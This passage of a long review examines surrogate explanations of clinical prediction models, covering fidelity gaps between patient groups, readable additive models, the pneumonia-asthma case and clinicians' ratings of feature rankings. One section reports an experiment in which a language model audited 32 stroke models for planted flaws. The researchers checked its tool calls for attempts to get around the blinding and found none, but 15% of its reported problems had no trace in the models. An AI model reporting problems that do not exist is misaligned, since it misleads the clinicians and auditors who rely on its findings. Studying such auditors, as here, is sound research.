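The same surrogate has a fidelity of 0.79 or 0.38 depending on the mix of patients. A report of fidelity therefore needs to describe the evaluation patients and give separate figures for any group the reader cares about.

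A ranking can also change while fidelity stays almost the same. In Burger's test on census data, redrawing the sample changed the top-ranked input in 8% of cases. Shuffling the values within columns, which breaks the links between inputs, changed it in 16% to 20%. The mean squared difference from the black box on held-out records still stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so the fidelity figures alone would not reveal that the rankings differed.

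### Fidelity gaps between groups of patients

Good average fidelity can hide a worse explanation for some groups of patients. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets. The one clinical dataset contained 21,139 intensive-care records from the MIMIC database, with 49 inputs and death in intensive care as the outcome. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes and fitted two kinds of global surrogate to each: a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, and a small decision tree. They then compared fidelity for men and women on held-out records.

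| Black box | Surrogate | Gap in agreement of decisions, in points | Gap in AUC, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | additive model | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Logistic regression | small tree | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Neural network | additive model | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Neural network | small tree | 2.0 | 3.0 |

AUC here measures fidelity, meaning how well the surrogate ranks the patients whom the black box classifies as likely to die above the others. The additive model is the closest of these surrogates to a logistic regression, and its gaps were small. The largest gap, 8.1 points, came from using a tree to approximate a logistic regression. It was more than twice the black box's own 3.6-point difference in accuracy between the sexes.

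The 21-point gap for which the paper is better known comes from LIME's local explanations of predictions about whether law students would pass the bar exam. It is how far the worst-served racial group fell below the average, and it is not evidence of a gap that size among patients.

The small gaps in agreement are also weak evidence that the surrogates worked equally well for both sexes. Balagopalan and colleagues measured agreement at a cut-off of 50%, and few intensive-care patients have a predicted risk above that. Even a poor surrogate would therefore agree with the black-box model on most patients of either sex. Comparing errors in log-odds for men and women would be more informative.

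Giving the groups equal weight did not reliably help. Balagopalan and colleagues resampled the smaller group until the groups were equal in size, then refitted the trees. This looked promising for the hospital network but considerably widened the gap for the hospital logistic regression. Across the datasets, the smallest group did not always have the worst explanations.

They also prove a result that matters when using a surrogate to look for discrimination. Suppose the black box predicts an average risk of 12% for men and 10% for women. The surrogate shows the same two-point difference only if its average error is the same for both sexes. An unpenalised logistic regression fitted to soft labels meets this condition exactly on its fitting population if sex is one of its inputs, because its average prediction for each sex then equals the black box's. Individual errors can still be larger for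 women, as long as they cancel out. If sex is missing from the table, the average errors may also differ between the sexes.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data and LIME to look for the causes of such gaps. Having few members of a group in the training data had little effect, with gaps of at most 1.6 points. Gaps reached about 4.5 points when the training data covered only a fifth of a group's range on one input. The largest gap was 27.6 points, when the input had a different effect on the outcome in each group. On real income data, neural networks still had gaps of around seven points between men and women even when the training data had equal numbers of each.

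This suggests that interactions are a more important cause than having too few patients. If a raised creatinine affects the predicted risk differently in men and women, adding the product of sex and creatinine to the surrogate would help more than adding patients.

No published study appears to have repeated the hospital test with global surrogates. The nearest recent work is *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compared a random forest with a logistic regression in 158 groups of intensive-care patients. In nine groups, the difference in how well the two models ranked patients by risk was distinguishable from a minimum the researchers had set in advance. Both models learned from recorded outcomes, so the comparison does not measure fidelity, but it shows that a forest and a logistic regression can differ more in some clinical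 groups than an overall comparison suggests.

### Short surrogates and faithful ones

A surrogate with more terms can match the black box's predictions more closely, but it is harder to read. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tree with only three levels of questions gave the same answer as a boosted-tree model for 92.1% of held-out income records. A deeper tree would match more often, but its rules would be longer.

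How much fidelity a short surrogate loses depends on the black box. *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays* describes a tree with five variables and seven splits that accounted for 88% of the variation in a random forest's predictions. The small trees that Elshawi and colleagues fitted to their hypertension forest accounted for only 30% to 40%. The clinical paper recommends enlarging the tree until it reaches an R² chosen in advance, so the length depends on the black box. It also warns that a global summary may not represent particular subgroups, which applies to surrogates of any length.

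Using several small models can also keep explanations short. *ExplainReduce* starts with hundreds of local models, each fitted around one record, and picks a handful that together describe the black box. On many of its 12 datasets, five models did about as well as 500. On the census data, a single linear model with few inputs came within the chosen error tolerance for only about 60% of records, but the single model's average error on new records was lower than the full set's. One reason may be that each new record is assigned its nearest neighbour's local model, which can be the wrong one. A hospital that used five regressions would have five rankings and would need to tell readers which patients each one covers.

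### Thirty-two stroke models and their planted flaws

Liu and Yang published the most informative experiment for clinical auditors in November 2026. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. They trained models on the 11,749 patients who joined before April 1995 and tested them on those who joined later. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model with some interactions), boosted trees and a neural network to predict each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. All had nearly equal accuracy.

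They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight clean models, giving 32 models in total. Each copy had one flaw, which a program chose at random within set limits and added to the model's log-odds:

| Kind of flaw | What changes | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | log-odds fall by 1.0 for patients with two or three stated characteristics | women with hemianopia, a loss of half the visual field |
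| Reversed risk factor | the factor's effect changes sign | drowsiness lowers the predicted risk of death |
| Implausible step | log-odds jump by 1.0, up or down, above a cut-off | risk of death jumps above a systolic pressure of 159 |

These errors are large. A fall of 1.0 in log-odds lowers a predicted risk from 50% to 27%. The subgroups made up 6% to 13% of the training patients, and some of the steps affected more than half.

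The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send inputs to the audited model and get log-odds back, but it could not see the model's code or any patient records. Its instructions were to explain what the model computes, write a surrogate, and list the model's problems and any relationships that a doctor would not expect. It was told the three kinds of problem, but not that anyone had planted flaws. It audited each model in three separate runs, with a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls per run.

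Liu and Yang set the rules for judging before the first audit, and a program applied them. They also read the auditor's tool calls from these 96 audits to check whether it had tried to get around the blinding, and found no attempts to look inside the model or the tool.

### A longer surrogate and a slightly better match

GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 on log-odds in later patients, compared with 0.959 for the surrogate specified by an analyst. The typical error in a patient's odds fell from a factor of about 1.20 to 1.13. GPT-6 Astra's surrogate was more faithful for 28 of the 32 models. Its surrogates were least faithful for the neural networks (mean R² of 0.941), as were the analyst's.

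The language model's surrogates were more accurate but much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. About 25 of the 128 were products of two inputs. The longer surrogates left 2.4% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4.1% for the analyst's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the language model could also choose its terms after testing each of the 32 models, whereas the analyst used the same terms for all of them. Liu and Yang say that the longer surrogates can be tested but that a clinician can't read them at a glance. To rank the 25 inputs, an analyst would have to combine the 128 terms of a typical surrogate into a score for each input.

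The auditor gained little from reading the weights of the two clean neural networks in addition to querying them. Its mean R² was 0.951 with both and 0.947 with queries alone.

### How many planted flaws the audits found

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 flaws rather than 72 audits. The one flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. Visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are, raised the log-odds of death by an average of 0.29 in the clean logistic regression and lowered them by the same amount in the flawed copy. The reversals GPT-6 Astra found had effects of at least 0.44. This suggests that smaller errors are harder to find, although one missed flaw can't establish a detection limit.

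A conventional script written by Liu and Yang did slightly better. It found all 24 flaws, and all 45 of its reports passed the check on the model. The script searches for subgroups whose predictions depart from the pattern of the other inputs, checks the direction of ten established risk factors, and looks for steps in the predictions across age, blood pressure and time since the stroke.

The comparison favours the script, because the people who wrote it knew which flaws to look for, gave it the list of risk factors, and used nearly the same measures in the script and in the check. The language model had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But its instructions named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect an unnamed kind. For an auditor with a specific list of concerns, a script is cheaper and more predictable.

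### What the coefficients would have shown

Liu and Yang used the analyst's surrogate only to measure fidelity, so they did not measure how often someone reading its coefficients would detect a planted flaw. Simple arithmetic suggests that this rate depends on the kind of flaw.

Reversing a risk factor in a linear black box changes its coefficient from, for example, 0.8 to −0.8. A reader who knows the factor's usual direction will notice the sign. But the clean and flawed models have the same ranking by absolute size, so a chart that shows only the size of each coefficient hides the error.

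An under-predicted subgroup is harder to detect. Suppose that half the patients are women and that 16% of patients, independent of sex, have hemianopia, so a flaw affecting women with hemianopia affects 8% of patients. If the black box is otherwise linear, the flaw lowers the coefficients in a least-squares surrogate without interactions by 0.5 for hemianopia and 0.16 for female sex. A hemianopia coefficient of 0.8 would fall to 0.3, which still looks plausible. Among patients with hemianopia, the surrogate overstates the black box's log-odds by 0.42 for women and understates them by 0.42 for men. If the black box's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.2, R² falls by only about 0.02.

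The results for the logistic regressions show that this can happen with real data. The analyst's surrogate had almost the same form as these models, so it could reproduce one without a planted flaw nearly perfectly. Six of the eight had a planted flaw, yet the lowest R² among them was 0.968. That is excellent fidelity by most standards, but it is compatible with an error that more than halves the odds for one patient in ten.

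Two further checks would help an analyst find the subgroup. The first compares the surrogate with an outcome regression, in which hemianopia would keep its coefficient of about 0.8 if the clean model was right. The second averages the surrogate's errors for each combination of two characteristics, which would reveal the difference of 0.42. This second check doesn't require outcome data, and Liu and Yang's script does something similar.

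A step in blood pressure would make a straight-line coefficient steeper or shallower. If the surrogate uses a smooth curve, as the analyst's did, the step appears as a sudden bend. Either way, the importance score for blood pressure changes, but the score alone doesn't show that a jump at one value caused the change.

### False alarms

The 96 audits reported 1,132 problems, many more than Liu and Yang had planted, and 81% of them were steps. A program could check 1,089 of the problems on the audited models, and 655 (60%) failed. To pass, a reported subgroup or step had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reported reversal had to appear in the factor's average effect.

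After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by what the models did:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share of the 1,089 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the reports below the threshold described small steps in boosted trees and explainable boosting machines. Both kinds of model are built from steps, so the reports were accurate, but the steps were too small to matter. The median step was 0.15, which would raise a risk of 20% to 22.5%. These reports should not count as fabrications, but a hospital would still have to sort through them. The more serious problem is that 15% of reports described something the program could not find in the model at all.

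In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the auditor listed the planted flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models. The first problem on those lists passed the check in only six audits, and the program found no trace of it in 11. A user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't assume that the first problem listed is serious.

These rates matter more when serious flaws are rare. Three quarters of the models in the experiment were flawed, which is probably far more than in practice. Suppose one clinical model in 20 has a flaw as large as the planted ones. In 100 models, the audit would find the flaw in about five, but it would also list problems for about 83 of the other 95. If the user checked only the first problem on each list, it would be confirmed for about five flawed models and 24 others, so about one confirmed problem in six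 would be a flaw of the planted kind. Checking takes little effort because a program can do it by querying the model, without patient outcomes.

### Unexpected relationships in later patients

An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. Liu and Yang tested this with 601 relationships that the auditor had found in the clean models but that were not on their list of established relationships. They counted a relationship as holding if, after adjustment for all 25 inputs, it had the predicted direction in patients who joined the trial later and its 95% interval excluded zero.

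| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held, among those that also passed a check on the training patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, from the clean models | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan of the training patients | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of inputs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

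All 17 established relationships in a positive control held in the later patients, so there were enough of these patients to confirm strong effects. There may have been too few to confirm weak ones, so some of the 533 relationships that did not hold could still be real.

The regression scan searched the training data directly, without using the black boxes. Its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates, which gave it an advantage in the first column. The difference disappeared after both lists went through the same check on the training patients. Many of the auditor's relationships came from more than one model. When each is counted only once per outcome, 19 held, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

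Studying the black boxes therefore added very little to what an ordinary regression analysis of the same patients could show. The auditor's estimates of which relationships would hold were also a weak guide, with an AUC of 0.66. Similarly, even if an unexpected coefficient in a surrogate describes the black box correctly, it may reflect noise in the training data, and an analyst needs outcomes from other patients to check.

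### From planted flaws to natural ones

The planted-flaw design is useful because researchers know the right answer and can count what an audit misses. With an ordinary clinical model, an audit that reports no problem could mean that the model is sound or that the audit failed. The experiment gives good evidence that an auditor with query access can find one large, sharply defined error of a familiar kind in a model with 25 readable inputs. However, it involved one language model and one dataset. The dataset is public and well studied, so the auditor may already have known a good deal about what predicts death after a stroke.

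Natural flaws are often smaller and less sharply defined than planted ones, and a model can have several at once. They also tend to arise differently. Liu and Yang added their flaws after training, so the flawed predictions contradict the patients' records, and comparing them with recorded outcomes would help expose the flaws. A natural flaw may be a pattern the model learned correctly from misleading records. The negative coefficient for hypertension in the pacemaker study by Lan and colleagues may be an example, and a surrogate and an outcome regression would probably agree on its sign. Detecting that kind of error requires knowledge of medicine and of how the hospital collected its data.

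The false-alarm figures are also harder to interpret than the detection rate. Nobody added flaws to the clean models, but these models learned from real records and may have had natural flaws. Some of the problems that passed the check on them could therefore be worth correcting. The experiment can't distinguish those from harmless quirks, because the right answer is known only for the planted flaws.

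Researchers could make the test more realistic by planting flaws in the training data, for example by changing some recorded outcomes in one subgroup so that the model learns the error, as some earlier tests of explanation methods did. Making the flaws gradually smaller would show how small a flaw can get before auditors start to miss it, and not telling auditors what kinds of problem to look for would show what they notice unprompted. Researchers could also give analysts a surrogate's coefficients for the same models, either alone or alongside an outcome regression, and measure how many flaws they find from the feature ranking.

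## Comparisons with models that need no surrogate

A hospital can avoid explaining a black box by using a model that people can read directly. If the readable model predicts as well as the black box, fitting a surrogate only adds a source of error. Whether the readable model predicts as well depends largely on the kind of data it receives.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. If a surrogate matched the black box perfectly, the hospital could use the surrogate and discard the black box. Otherwise, the surrogate misdescribes some decisions (10% of them if the two models agree on 90%), and the hospital has two models to check for errors instead of one.

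Anyone who has both models can compare their outputs to see whether they disagree for a given patient. A harder problem is that two models can agree while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect after adjusting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so race may only have compensated for the linear model's poor fit to age and criminal history.

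Rudin suggests calling surrogate models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A surrogate's ranking can still be useful as a summary, because it shows how predictions vary with the inputs across a population. This doesn't require the surrogate to match the black-box model perfectly for every patient.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well, at least for tables of meaningful inputs. With limited data, many different models predict about equally well, and a large set of such models probably includes a readable one. That isn't guaranteed, so developers have to try to build one. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring developers to report how accurate readable models are.

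### Replies to Rudin

People who need to know what a black box relies on often can't replace it. For example, an auditor examining a commercial warning score that hospitals already use can't choose a different model. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret, and sees policy as the only remedy.

Other black boxes read images or notes, which have no named columns for a regression to use. For images, Rudin offers a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of its training images and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from, but the example used bird photographs, not medical scans.

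*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) accepts that approximations can be unreliable, but argues that every technology can fail and that a method can still be useful if people know how to counter its failures. This is a reasonable defence of surrogates with published fidelity, but not of those in the many clinical studies that never measured fidelity.

*OASIS +*, a paper on predicting deaths in intensive care, argues that models should meet the same standard as medicines. By that standard, hospitals should adopt a model, whether or not it is interpretable, if patients do better in a randomised trial when doctors have its predictions. However, a trial exposes patients to the model's errors, so someone must first decide that the model is safe enough to test.

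### Accuracy on tables of patient data

For tables of named inputs, most of the evidence supports Rudin. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compares additive models with logistic regression and black boxes for predicting pneumonia deaths and 30-day readmissions. *Towards interpretable machine learning for clinical decision support* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2022) makes the same comparison for predicting deaths among intensive-care patients. The table gives AUCs on test patients.

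| Task | Logistic regression | Additive model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.843 | 0.858 | 0.849 (boosting) |
| Readmission (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 (boosting) |
| Death in intensive care (Walters and colleagues) | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.815 (neural network) |

The readmission test included about 9,000 readmissions, so logistic regression's 0.03 shortfall in AUC is too large to be due to chance. But the additive model did as well as boosting, so the hospital would have gained nothing by choosing a black box. The neural network did slightly better in intensive care, but the 95% interval for each AUC there extends more than 0.03 either way.

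*Development and validation of an interpretable neural network* (Lee, Samad and colleagues, 2021) used 59,985 records to predict deaths in hospital after surgery. Its additive network had an AUC of 0.921, against 0.912 for logistic regression, but only 87 of the 11,997 test patients died and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Logistic regression had the better average precision (0.207 against 0.176), which measures how common deaths are among the patients a model ranks highest.

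Lee and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93 from earlier studies of deep networks and random forests, including a deep network they had tested on the same patients. They did not train a new deep network for the comparison.

In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained models on six databases to predict dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder, and tested them on eleven. On held-out patients from the same database, they found no significant difference between logistic regression, boosted trees and two kinds of deep network. In other databases, logistic regression and boosted trees did better than the deep networks, but not for the two largest datasets.

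The study reduced a year of diagnoses and prescriptions to yes/no inputs without their order, so deep networks had little chance to excel. The network that Che and colleagues trained on daily measurements in sequence did score higher than logistic regression.

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on large and varied data before they are applied to a hospital's table. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) explains that the TabPFN family takes the hospital's labelled patients as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. The latest version of TabPFN accepts up to a million patients.

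*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUCs for TabPFN and logistic regression on nine patient datasets. TabPFN's was higher on seven, but the two AUCs were within 0.016 of each other on every dataset except a kidney one, where TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688. A hospital therefore can't assume logistic regression will be good enough without testing it.

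In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than boosted trees on small datasets for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. On two intensive-care databases it scored lower, with 0.792 against 0.819 for boosted trees on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

Both papers also tested a version of TabPFN on SUPPORT2, a dataset of seriously ill patients. It scored 0.979 in one paper and 0.848 in the other, probably because they prepared the data differently. This gap is about ten times the difference between TabPFN and logistic regression on that dataset, which suggests the choice of inputs and outcome can matter much more than the choice of model.

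The models in Liu and Yang's stroke audit, from logistic regression to a neural network, also had nearly equal C statistics (the same as AUC for a yes/no outcome), between 0.789 and 0.794. The pattern may differ outside medicine. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets.

### Generalised additive models

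A generalised additive model replaces each straight line in a logistic regression with a curve. The version that Caruana and colleagues use also has terms for pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here fⱼ is the curve for input j, which a doctor can read from a graph, and fⱼₖ is the interaction between inputs j and k, which appears as a heat map. Training first builds the curves from many small decision trees, then adds the pairs of inputs that best account for what the curves miss. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 pairs.

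Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and add the difference to β₀. They suggest ranking the terms by the drop in AUC when a term is removed, by its accuracy on its own, or by its largest contribution for any patient. They consider no single measure correct and prefer a combination.

These measures can rank features differently. In the pneumonia model, age moves the log-odds from about −0.27 below age 50 to +0.35 at 86, while a temperature above 41.5°C adds 1 or more. Temperature therefore ranks above age by largest contribution. But such fevers are rare, so age might well rank higher by average absolute contribution.

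Centring the curves also matters. Lee and colleagues ranked inputs by their average contribution without centring. Adding 1 to an input's curve and subtracting 1 from the intercept changes no predictions, but it could move that input to the top of their ranking. Taking the average absolute contribution after centring avoids this problem.

### A separate logistic regression for each patient

Yamashita, Shibahara and Kuwata (2020), in *A point-wise linear model reveals reasons for 30-day readmission*, describe a deep network that produces a separate logistic regression for each patient. Leaving out the intercept, the model is

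$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_j \xi_j(x)\,x_j, \qquad \xi_j(x) = w_j\,\eta_j(x)$$

The network uses all of a patient's inputs x to compute a number ηⱼ for each input. Multiplying ηⱼ by wⱼ, a weight shared by all patients, gives the patient's coefficient ξⱼ for that input. A simpler version without the shared weights overfitted an artificial dataset in which one class forms a ring around the other, while the full version separated the two classes. The paper tests the method only on artificial data, so it provides no evidence about accuracy on patients.

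The absolute size of ξⱼ measures importance for one patient, and its average over all patients gives a global ranking. But different coefficients can produce exactly the same predictions. Take the earlier black box with log-odds of −2 − A + B + 2AB, where each input is present in half the patients, independently. A point-wise network can reproduce it in at least two ways:

| Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Average size for A | Average size for B |
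|---|---|---|---|
| −1 + 2B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 + 2A | 1 | 2 |

The inputs tie in one version, while B ranks first in the other. Patient data can't determine which version is right, so the ranking may depend on how training happened to go.

A patient's coefficient can also have the opposite sign to the effect of changing the input. In the second version, A always has a coefficient of −1, yet adding A to a patient who has B raises the log-odds by 1, because it also changes B's coefficient. A centred additive model with a pair term is clearer here. B shifts the log-odds by 1 in either direction, the pair shifts them by 0.5, and A has no separate effect.

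### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

The project also trained a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was true in the records. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often sought care sooner. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home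 without the care that had kept their risk low.

The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowered risk. The researchers knew ways to correct this in a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns it had learned. In the logistic regression, they could correct it by changing one coefficient to zero or a positive number.

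Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 1,542 had died. The model showed the same effect for asthma, and also lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for similar reasons. An expert can delete such a curve or redraw it by hand. But the records include few asthma patients who went without intensive care, so it is hard to tell from them how far to raise the curve for asthma.

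### Would a surrogate have revealed the asthma effect?

A surrogate logistic regression would probably also have had a negative coefficient for asthma, if asthma was among its inputs, because the regression trained on outcomes had one and a surrogate of an accurate network should have similar coefficients. To notice this, a reader would still have had to look at the coefficient's sign and not just its size.

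The researchers had already found, from the rules and the logistic regression, that asthma lowered predicted risk. A surrogate would have tested their assumption that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but changing the asthma input for real patients and rerunning the network would have tested it more directly. Comparing the surrogate with an outcome regression would not have revealed the problem, because asthma would lower predicted risk in both.

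It is less clear whether a surrogate would have exposed the other patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract on the same work, explains that the 1990s researchers did not know about the effects of chest pain and heart disease because the rule system had not learned them. But the project also had a logistic regression, and either its coefficients did not show these effects or nobody noticed them. The same could have happened with a surrogate's coefficients.

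A linear surrogate would also have hidden some problems that the additive model's curves revealed. The curve for heart rate, for example, was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which a single coefficient would not have shown. Caruana and colleagues found that the data had no recorded values in that range, apparently because someone had coded all normal heart rates as zero.

The larger advantage of the readable model is that the problem is easier to fix. Editing a surrogate's coefficient does not change the black box's predictions. Developers could retrain the black box without the asthma input, but the network might partly reconstruct asthma from related inputs such as wheezing.

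### Can every black box become an additive model?

In *Open your black box classifier*, Lisboa (2023) argues that developers can convert existing black boxes into readable models. In the preprint's abstract, Lisboa claimed that this works "without loss of performance" for any black box that predicts probabilities from tabular data. The published abstract omits that claim, but in the article's text Lisboa still describes a way to open such models without sacrificing predictive performance.

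The method starts from an exact identity. The log-odds v of any black box with d inputs can be written as

$$v(x) = v_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(x_1,\dots,x_d)$$

In the version that Walters and colleagues use, v₀ is the prediction for a patient with median values on every input. The curve fⱼ is the change in prediction when only input j moves to the patient's value, and each term with more inputs adds the part of their joint effect that terms with fewer inputs miss. The full expansion reproduces the model's predictions exactly, but a model with 14 inputs has 16,384 terms. Any difference from those predictions comes from the next step, which keeps only the 105 terms that involve one or two inputs and then uses an L1-penalised logistic regression to select and reweight them.

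Walters and colleagues tested the method on 7,532 intensive-care admissions. On the test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.797, and the black boxes and their additive versions scored as follows:

| Black box | AUC of the black box | AUC of its additive version |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Random forest | 0.797 | 0.770 |
| Boosted trees | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Support vector machine | 0.732 | 0.794 |

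The neural network lost almost nothing and the random forest lost the most. But the dataset is an easy test, because most effects were close to linear and plain logistic regression matched or beat three of the four black boxes. *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results on other data. On a diabetes dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.902 and its additive versions had AUCs between 0.889 and 0.905.

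These results show that the additive models predict well, but they don't show that the models reproduce the black boxes. The L1-penalised regression is fitted to recorded outcomes, so it produces a new prediction model that uses curves from the black box. The difference is clearest for the support vector machine, whose additive version was much more accurate than the original.

The claim is also false for some possible black boxes. Suppose a black box uses three independent yes/no findings, each present in half the patients, and correctly predicts a 90% risk when an odd number are present and 10% otherwise. Its AUC is 0.90. Patients with the same values on any two of the findings have an average risk of 50%. The best model without a three-way interaction term therefore predicts 50% for everyone and has an AUC of 0.5.

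Such a pattern would be very unusual in medicine. Lisboa says only that terms with up to two inputs "appear to be sufficient", and he attributes this to noise in the data. His claim is about typical datasets, and a developer can test it on new patients by comparing the additive model's accuracy with the black box's.

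## Studies of clinicians who read feature rankings

The coefficients of a surrogate or a prediction model are useful only if people read them correctly. Researchers have asked clinicians which explanations they like, tested what readers understand, and recorded how explanations change decisions. Each of these needs its own evidence, because readers can like an explanation they don't understand, and understanding it may not improve their decisions. Researchers do not appear to have tested clinicians on a ranking from a global surrogate. The available studies used rankings measured on the black box, coefficients of regressions that served as the prediction model, or explanations of single predictions.

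### What regulators and clinicians said about three rankings

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, convened the expert group behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*. Its 18 members, six of whom wrote the paper, included regulators, clinicians and data scientists. Over four workshops they discussed three models of heart-attack risk, trained on 10,000 synthetic patient records. After a short tutorial, they saw one global ranking of each model's inputs. The random forest's ranking used Gini importance, which measures how much the trees' splits on an input help to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

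| Rank | Logistic regression, by odds ratio | Random forest, by Gini importance | Neural network, by permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | history of angina | age | history of angina |
| 2 | atrial fibrillation | history of angina | age |
| 3 | rheumatoid arthritis | weight | atrial fibrillation |
| 4 | kidney disease | systolic pressure | kidney disease |
| 5 | living in the North East | variability of systolic pressure | smoking |

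The regulators valued these rankings. They took the differences between the columns as a reason to assess several models before choosing one, and the paper suggests that the models may have learned differently. The table is weak evidence that they did, because each column uses a different measure as well as a different model. For example, age is not among the regression's ten highest odds ratios, the lowest of which is 1.59. This may only be because the regression measured age in years, which would make its odds ratio look small.

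The clinicians were less interested in how the models worked. Before using such a system, they wanted a short briefing on what it takes into account. They also found LIME's bar charts for single patients slow and hard to interpret, although the data scientists had thought the charts were simple.

### High ratings from small groups

Clinicians usually rate feature rankings favourably. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed ten cardiologists and internal-medicine doctors explanations of heart-disease predictions for three patients. In 30-minute sessions, the doctors rated the usefulness of each type of explanation from 1 to 5. Global SHAP plots averaged 4.5, statements about how changing one input would alter the prediction averaged 4.2, and LIME averaged 3.1.

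The gap between SHAP and LIME is probably too large to be due to chance, even with only ten raters. But the SHAP plots described the whole model and the LIME charts described single patients, so the doctors may have preferred global explanations to local ones, whatever the method. They also saw SHAP charts for single patients. Scores for those charts could have settled the question, but the paper gives none.

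The doctors' comments are more worrying than the scores. One praised the global plots for highlighting "the most important risk drivers". Another liked statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%" because "I can tell the patient what to change". Such a statement describes how the model's prediction would change, not what lowering a patient's cholesterol would achieve. An explanation may therefore score well partly because readers mistakenly think it shows what would lower a patient's risk.

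Other surveys have similar limits. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports on heartbeats increased their trust, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60, but the paper warns against treating these scores as evidence of clinical benefit. The cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP best but wanted it combined with other kinds of explanation.

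Readers' ratings of explanations also depend on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures how a prediction changes when one input is removed. Members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1. But with format taken into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that the readers mainly preferred text.

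### What people can work out from logistic coefficients

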